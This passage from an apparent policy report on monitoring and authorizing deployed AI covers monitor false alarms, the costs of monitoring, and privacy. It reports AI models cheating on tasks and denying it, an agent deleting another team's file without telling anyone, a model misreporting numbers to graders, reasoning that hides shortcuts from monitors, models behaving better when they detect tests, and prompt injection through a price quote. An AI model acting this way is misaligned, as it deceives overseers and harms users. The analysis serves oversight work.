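This problem is much worse for a service that thousands of organizations rely on. FedRAMP found it very hard to refuse Microsoft's GCC High, and the State Department kept unauthorized systems running because its missions needed them. Early on, when a cap is still easy to impose, an approver could limit the number of customers until the evidence is complete. Later, it could bar new customers or switch off one dangerous function for everyone. Hospitals and other critical users could also be required to keep a working alternative, which would cost money every year and might never be needed.

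Withdrawing authorization has little effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A regulator could order cloud companies to stop offering the model, but that would not affect private copies. The decision to publish therefore has to account for what other people may do with the model later. Evaluators should test it with its safeguards removed, after further training on dangerous material, and with better tools and far more computing power. They also need a margin for methods nobody has invented yet. The size of that margin is hard to set because performance can rise sharply without any new training, as when two software settings tripled OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3.

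A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service for several months and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. This would provide some evidence about how people use the model, but little about what they could do with it after removing the safeguards.

Open weights have one advantage for continuous authorization. A company that runs its own copy of a model decides when to update it, so the developer cannot make the company's approval outdated by replacing the model.

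### Where the comparison with government IT breaks down

Federal officials can order most of their systems shut down, though they are often reluctant to. They can also look up many of the flaws in those systems. A known software vulnerability usually has a public identifier, a severity rating and a patch, so an official can ask whether the team has installed the patch. The SolarWinds attack showed that lists of known vulnerabilities are incomplete, but there is nothing as useful for AI.

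On November 9, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and possible defenses, with comments due by December 18. It should give evaluators common names for types of attack, but the finance chief cannot use it to determine whether this purchasing agent will obey an instruction hidden in a price quote. There may also be no patch for such a flaw, because an attacker can reword the examples a developer has trained the model to resist. A count of unfixed flaws would therefore be close to meaningless for an agent, although it has some meaning for a server.

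Unlike a server being scanned for flaws, an AI model can often tell a test from real use and could hide what it can do. This makes evidence that a model lacks a capability particularly fragile. DeepMind's safety case relies on tests in which Gemini did poorly at stealth and situational awareness, but a model that was good at both would be best able to do poorly on those tests on purpose.

Approvers should give more weight to evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. For example, a company's server can block a payment to an unapproved supplier whether or not the agent knows it is in a test. This only works for harms that require an action a server can check. If the danger is the answer itself, such as instructions for making a pathogen, a filter can block some answers, but evaluators still have to test what the model knows and accept a less certain result.

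## Monitoring AI systems in use: what to measure and what it costs

An approval can stay current only if someone notices when the system goes wrong. Companies already collect a lot of data about AI systems in use, but they have no agreed way of turning it into evidence. In 2025, NIST's testing center held three workshops on monitoring and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) reports that participants agreed monitoring was needed but often didn't know what to measure, how often, or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. The review of open problems in risk management by Ziosi and colleagues excludes monitoring to keep its scope manageable.

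Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds. For the retailer's refund agent, these would cover whether it still handles refunds correctly, whether the service stays up, how customers and staff interact with it, whether anyone is attacking or misusing it, whether it follows the rules, and what wider effects it has on people. Workshop participants put relatively more emphasis than the papers on how people interact with AI systems, and relatively less on security. Researchers may therefore be neglecting some concerns of the people who run these systems, though notes from three workshops can't show how common each problem is.

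### Who holds which signals

No single organization sees everything an AI system does. If a retailer uses a model to handle refunds, the developer may see the request and the model's answer, but not what the retailer's software did with the answer. The retailer can see that a refund was wrong, but not whether other businesses have the same fault. Employers can't see how their staff use AI tools through personal accounts, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what happens on private copies.

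Even complete logs don't show which answers were wrong. A refund that looked correct may turn out to be fraudulent when a bank disputes it six weeks later. For many tasks, the right answer is known only later, costs a lot to establish, or is never known.

Incident reports depend on someone recognizing a harm and reporting it. One workshop participant complained that incident monitoring relies heavily on news coverage. The public databases use different criteria, companies have little incentive to report, and no central body collects the reports. Small harms are especially easy to miss. If an agent wrongly refuses 2 percent of $10 refunds, most customers will let it go and none will see the pattern. Pop-up surveys don't solve this, because people tend to answer them only when unhappy.

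Asking the model is not a reliable alternative. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks; all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

| Signal | Who holds it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data and logs | The developer, the hosting company and the business each hold a part | Events in the other companies' systems; personal accounts and private copies |
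| Incident reports and complaints | Whoever receives them, and a few public databases | Harm that nobody recognizes or reports |
| Automated flags | Whoever runs the monitor | Anything the monitor doesn't look for, and some of what it does |
| Repeated tests | The developer, the business or an evaluator | Behavior outside the tests, and faults that affect only some users |
| Outside scoreboards | The organization that runs the tests | The customer's own tools, instructions and data |

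### What to watch first

Workshop participants also warned of the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data is easiest to get. iPost, for example, graded embassies only on their Windows computers. An AI team might similarly count wrong answers because they are common and easy to find.

Srivastava proposes comparing failures by their expected loss, which is the chance that a failure happens, times the chance that it gets past the controls and does harm, times the average size of that harm. Suppose the refund agent gives a wrong delivery date in 1 of every 100 conversations, half of these mistakes inconvenience a customer, and each inconvenience costs $2. The expected loss is one cent per conversation. Suppose the agent also tries to pay a fraudster in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, the server lets through a fifth of these payments, and each costs $500. The expected loss is again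 one cent per conversation, but a count of errors would put almost all the attention on delivery dates.

Each of the formula's three parts needs its own source of evidence, and the formula works poorly for harms that nobody can sensibly price. It also leaves out misuse in which the system works as designed. Still, it gives a team a reason to watch rare payments as closely as common mistakes.

### Ten failures in ten million runs

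Rare failures are hard to find in tests and in use. Suppose a popular service handles 10 million runs a day, and the developer saw no failures in 3,000 independent tests before release. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to about 10,000 failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

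If the true rate is 1 in a million, the service fails 10 times a day. The 3,000 tests had a 0.3 percent chance of showing at least one such failure, so the developer has to look for them in real use. Suppose an automated monitor catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other runs. It finds 8 failures a day and misses 2, but it raises about 10,000 false flags. Checking the flags at five minutes each takes more than 830 hours a day, which would require over 100 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week.

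The developer could review a random tenth of the flags or add a second automatic check. The table assumes that the second check keeps 90 percent of the real failures and 1 percent of the false flags.

| Approach | Real failures found per day | False flags to review per day | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every flag | 8 | About 10,000 | 834 hours |
| Review a random tenth of the flags | 0.8 | About 1,000 | 83 hours |
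| Review only flags that pass a second check | 7.2 | About 100 | 9 hours |

The second check is the better choice if it works this well. But its value depends on it making different mistakes from the first monitor. If both run on the same model, they may flag the same harmless requests and miss the same attacks.

Tests of real monitors suggest that false alarms are a serious problem. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models searched agents' logs for reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score. The models caught about 98 percent of it but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. They also caught 71 to 81 percent of cases of deliberate underperformance, though the researchers had made up all of these.

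Three false alarms for every two catches is far better than the 1,250 false flags for each real failure in the example, but the ratio depends on how common the misbehavior is. If cheating were 100 times rarer and the monitor made errors at the same rates, it would raise at least 150 false alarms for each catch. So a monitor that performs well on logs full of cheating may be almost unusable on ordinary traffic.

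Reviewers can also dismiss a flag that is correct. peralice, who helps build a test of cheating at Goodhart Labs, describes such a case in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). Automatic graders had marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's work as cheating, but the model's explanations were so plausible that peralice suspected bugs in the graders. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. A reviewer who has just dismissed a thousand false flags would be even more likely to believe the model.

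### Checking the monitor

Reading unflagged runs at random would do little to show the developer that its monitor misses 2 failures in 10, because staff would have to read about 5 million runs to find one failure.

A more practical method is to plant known failures and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 80 out of 100, its true catch rate for failures of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 percent. If the planted failures are easier to catch than real ones, this estimate will overstate how well the monitor works in use. METR's researcher used a similar method at Anthropic by playing a misbehaving model. Srivastava would require independent tests of monitors and also ask whether a named person can act on an alert before the harm exceeds what the company has agreed to tolerate.

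Reading random runs works for more common faults. Suppose an update introduces a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 runs, and staff read 300 random runs a day, which takes 25 staff hours. They have a 26 percent chance of seeing the fault on the first day and a 95 percent chance of seeing it within ten days. After ten days, the fault will have affected about 100,000 runs.

Workshop participants did not agree on how often to check AI systems in use. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A sensible interval depends on how much harm can build up between checks. Ten days between checks may be tolerable when the problem is clumsy wording, but not when the system handles payments.

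### Gemini 4 Argon and the hidden shortcuts

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. This can happen to AI monitoring even when nobody intends it, because training changes a model to improve its score.

When a model plans to take a shortcut, the plan often appears in its written reasoning, where a monitor can find it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) estimates what happens when training acts directly on that reasoning. The estimate comes from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

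*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from two comparable training runs. In the first, the frequency of words associated with cheating fell by 61 percent during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In the second run, where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheats about as often as before, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions in the first run.

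Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start and that cheating rose in line with the signs of it. The count would be 126 by the end. Cheats mentioned in the model's reasoning would fall from 89 to 80, while unmentioned cheats would rise from 11 to 46. A monitor that checked only the reasoning would show a modest improvement, and one that counted suspicious words would show a large one, even though the model was cheating more.

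Keeping the reasoning out of training avoids this pressure, but it doesn't guarantee the reasoning is honest. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability did not exist yet. A company that relies on reading a model's reasoning should repeat such tests on each new model.

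Managers can also make a measure unreliable by rewarding people for it. If a company rewards its monitoring team for having few open alerts, the team can raise the threshold for an alert. CISA's AWARE score had a related problem, because agencies could improve it without making the repairs that mattered most to them. The safest course is to keep at least one measure that plays no part in training, bonuses or public rankings, and to investigate whenever its results conflict with those of the others.

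### Gray Swan's scoreboard

An outside organization can provide such a measure. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, and Gray Swan tests each new release. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident.

One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without telling anyone.

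OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 62.8 percent. Two newer Google models that Gray Swan lists six days apart in November cheated in 18.6 and 8.0 percent. A business choosing between these two models from the same family could more than halve the cheating rate on these tasks by picking the one with the lower score.

Small differences are much less informative. If a score of 0.8 percent came from 2 cheats in 250 runs, for example, the true rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.9 percent. That score would then be statistically indistinguishable from GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1 percent. Repeated runs of one scenario also tend to resemble each other, which increases the uncertainty.

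Benchmarks can also disagree. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's test. On Goodhart Labs' unfinished benchmark, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. Both results could be right because the tasks differ, but a business can't assume that either benchmark's rates apply to its own agent.

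A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being benchmarked. In one test designed to tempt models to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a low cheating rate could partly reflect how well a model recognizes tests.

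Gray Swan's scores for resisting misuse also need careful interpretation, because they measure the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, and an attacker can keep trying. For requests for help with chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 51 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra and 95 percent against Gemini 4 Neon. A developer that notices repeated attempts and closes the account could keep the real figures much lower, but the scores don't measure whether developers do this.

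A scoreboard based only on tests of new releases could miss updates like those OpenAI made to GPT-4o under the same name, so testing each new release is not continuous monitoring.

### What monitoring costs

Participants in NIST's workshops often mentioned the cost of monitoring, particularly for agents that work on long tasks, but Rao and colleagues give no prices. The few available figures cover different things:

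- METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits in its six-day investigation at OpenAI.
- One run of GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark cost about $26,000 to $38,000 in the standard setup. Repeating it every month would cost roughly $310,000 to $460,000 a year.
- Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes to people who try to break models' safeguards. Spread over its 19 contests since September 2024, this comes to at least $52,000 each.

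None of these includes the staff who design the tests and interpret the results, who can easily be the largest cost. In the example of 10 million daily runs, if a reviewer costs $40 an hour, reviewing every flag would cost about $33,000 a day, or $12 million a year. That is only a third of a cent per run, but more than $4,000 for each failure found. This is too much to pay to recover a $50 refund, but well worth it if each failure exposed a hospital's records. With the second check, reviewers would cost about $130,000 a year, or $50 per failure found.

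Monitoring may also make the product worse or more expensive. Rao and colleagues cite the idea of a "monitorability tax", in which developers accept a slightly weaker model or higher running costs so that people can still follow what their agents are doing. Some organizations can't find the staff at a price they are willing to pay. One participant warned that a company without enough experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence".

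### Who would pay

A small business can monitor its own agent with little staff time, but it can't detect rare failures on its own. If the retailer handles 1,000 refunds a day, a monitor with the same false-flag rate raises about one false flag a day, which takes five minutes to check. But a failure that occurs once in a million runs would appear about once every three years. The developer sees the traffic of thousands of such businesses and could notice the pattern within days.

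It therefore makes sense for each business to pay for monitoring its own tools and permissions, and for the developer to pay for finding faults in the model that affect many customers. Each would also be paying to find the problems it can fix, though the developer would presumably pass its cost on in its prices.

The market is unlikely to produce enough monitoring without a requirement. One workshop participant said that customers have no reason to pay extra for these features unless they want them. Customers may well pay for monitoring that catches an agent wasting their money, but they have much less reason to pay for monitoring that detects when a system helps someone else with a weapon to use against other people. The law could require developers to bear that cost, as it already does for other safety measures.

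Outside evaluators need a different funding arrangement so that they don't depend on the developers they test. Governments could charge large developers a levy and use it to fund evaluators the developers don't choose. The levy would have to cover yearly running costs as well as the first set of tests. Participants complained that third-party evaluations tend to be one-off events, and a grant that pays only for setting up a scoreboard would lead to the same problem.

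### The people in the logs

Monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy, since their conversations can include medical problems, family disputes and confidential work. In the example of 10 million daily runs, reviewing every flag means that strangers read about 10,000 innocent people's conversations a day. The second check reduces this to about 100, so better monitors protect privacy as well as saving money.

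Removing names from monitoring data does not fully protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues explain that timestamps and other details of an agent's activity could let an outsider work out who was using it. Tools that search for personal data also mostly miss sensitive material that contains no name or number, such as a sexually explicit story. Some monitoring requires collecting more personal information. For example, a developer might want to find out whether its users are children, since that would change how serious a bad answer is.

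Companies can reduce the intrusion by studying groups of conversations instead of individual ones. Anthropic's Clio tool does this, and its developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. Group summaries could show that many people use a model for relationship advice but hide the one person in a million who is trying to make a pathogen. Too much privacy protection can also slow repairs, as when Anthropic's controls limited what its engineers could see while Claude's answers were getting worse.

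When an agent acts through software, a company can often monitor its actions without reading the conversation. The retailer could record the amount of each refund, the account it went to and whether the server allowed it. Those records would show a sudden rise in refunds to new accounts. When a user seeks help with weapons, the conversation may be the only evidence. The case for reading private messages is strongest there, provided the developer keeps the list of forbidden subjects short, uses software for the initial screening and records which employees read what.

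Deleting logs quickly protects users' privacy but can destroy evidence. In the purchasing example, a supplier planted a false bank account number in a quote in October, and the agent used it in December. If the company deleted its logs after 30 days, it would find the bad payment but not the quote that caused it. It could keep suppliers' documents for a year and employees' conversations for a month, since the documents contain most of the evidence and fewer private details.

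The law and customers' contracts limit what companies can share with each other. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent, and developers often promise business customers that their information will stay private. A hospital may have good reasons to insist on such a promise, but if its contract stops the developer from reading its traffic, the hospital has to do the monitoring itself and report any faults to the developer.
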